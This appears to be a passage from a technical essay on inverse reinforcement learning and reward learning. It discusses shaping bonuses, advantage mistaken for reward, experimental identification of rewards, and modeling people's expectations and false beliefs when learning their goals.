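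Even carelessly chosen bonuses may be harmless if the terminal goal is still easy to reach. If we raise $\epsilon$ to 0.5 in the three-state example, a round trip takes only four steps on average, and the proxy misleads the agent only when the degree of conflation exceeds about 0.63. A robot that works through a list of subgoals once, in order, can't get stuck either, because it earns no further reward for a subgoal after reaching it. But it may still pursue a subgoal that has become useless, such as going to the left door after someone has removed the wall.

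Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider another possibility. People may judge a clip by how good its actions were compared with the best available, which the *advantage* measures:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, stepping right has an advantage of 0 and stepping left has an advantage of −0.171. If a learner mistakes these advantages for rewards, each lap of pacing back and forth lowers its total reward, and the optimal policy stays the same. Treating advantage as reward is equivalent to adding a potential-based bonus with $\Phi=V^*$. Knox and colleagues explored this as a reason the standard method works so well in practice despite describing human preferences poorly.

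Whether a learner can safely mistake means for ends therefore depends partly on what people's choices express. Even the safe case is sensitive to errors in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues report that agents in Knox and colleagues' experiments performed poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Separating means from ends by experiment

An experimenter can change the environment so that the means no longer leads to the end. If Alice eats vegetables but switches to ice cream as soon as a healthy version is available, she probably wanted the vegetables for her health. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) develops this idea for an observer who can choose the environments.

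In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a place $y$ that lies on some of those paths. Both explanations predict the same behavior. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding too. Another maze shows how the two rewards compare, because the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

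Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* because a further experiment can remove it. No experiment can determine the reward's scale and zero point or rule out a constant reward.

An experimenter who could set every transition probability would need very few environments to measure how much an agent values each state. The experimenter would first offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. For every other state, the agent would then choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, an agent that is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best values that state at 0.3. By testing all the states at once and halving the range of possible answers each time, the experimenter could measure 100 states to within 0.01 in about 20 environments.

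Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. In a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.97 if the experimenter chose the mazes at random and 0.27 if a program chose each maze to rule out as many rewards as possible. These figures assume that the agent acts optimally and that the experimenter sees what it would do in every cell.

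Related results need less control. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if an agent also values randomness in its own behavior, as the AIRL learner does, observing it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that a reward learned from suitably different environments can transfer to new ones even if those environments don't identify it completely.

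Changing the walls can't reveal a potential-based bonus, because the derivation above holds for any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh exclude such bonuses by assuming that reward depends only on the agent's current state, so the agent can't gain something on entering a state and lose it on leaving. Missing such a bonus matters little to a helper, because the bonus would never change what the person does as long as their discount factor stayed the same.

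### Modeling what people expect

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, keep the comparisons between clips but change the model of how people choose. They score a clip that ends in state $s_T$ by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The first part is the reward in the clip, and the second is what the person expects to follow. The learner estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the choices. In the chess example, it can attribute the preference for capturing a queen to $V$ and reserve $r$ for winning.

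The expectation may be wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares a clip of one step left, toward the edge of a grid, with a clip of two steps toward the treasure. If they wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that the robot will reappear on the other side, they may prefer the step left. A learner that assumes the person knows the grid would conclude that they want the robot at the left edge. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return attributes the mistake to $V$ and still learns that the goal is the treasure.

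Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures and the person judges each clip by how they imagine it would continue. Any pair $(r,V)$ that accounts for all their choices then has a correct $r$, even if they have false beliefs about the environment. The method also works if the person ignores what happens after the clip, because the learner can set $V$ to zero. It can fail if the person judges clips by advantage and has false beliefs about the environment.

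Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them believed the grid wrapped around. They often chose different clips, yet the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 states, even though the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes.

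Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person then expects the same future after either clip, and only the reward along the way can affect the choice. With Alice, this would mean offering two dishes she believes are equally healthy. If she picks ice cream, the assistant learns about her taste.

The method doesn't apply directly to demonstrations. Someone comparing clips sees how each one turns out and can judge whether the outcome meets their goals, but a demonstration shows only what the person did. Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take stronger assumptions when a person's actions are the only evidence.

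### Asking

A helper could also ask Alice why she eats vegetables, which is useful if she knows her reasons. The question has to cover situations that haven't happened, because in her kitchen as it is, "I want vegetables" is the right answer under both explanations. Asking "Would you still want them if ice cream were just as healthy?" separates the two. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot act together so that the person can clear up the robot's uncertainty. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this work considers only one environment, where the ambiguity between rewards remains. The Atari results also suggest asking again as the helper's behavior changes, since people can then object to a mistake that nobody foresaw.

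### Means that become ends

For people, a means can also become an end. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to enjoy it and keep running after reaching the target. The 14-month-olds who switched on a lamp with their foreheads may have wanted the light, or they may have wanted to do it the way the adult did. A similar shift can happen over evolutionary time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats surviving long enough to reproduce as an organism's terminal goal, and activities such as keeping its temperature steady as instrumental. But an animal doesn't have to know this, and can play for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often use the indirect benefits of food and play to explain why the desire for them seems to be inborn. A helper that learned years ago that Alice ate vegetables only for her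 health should check again before replacing them, because she may like them by now.
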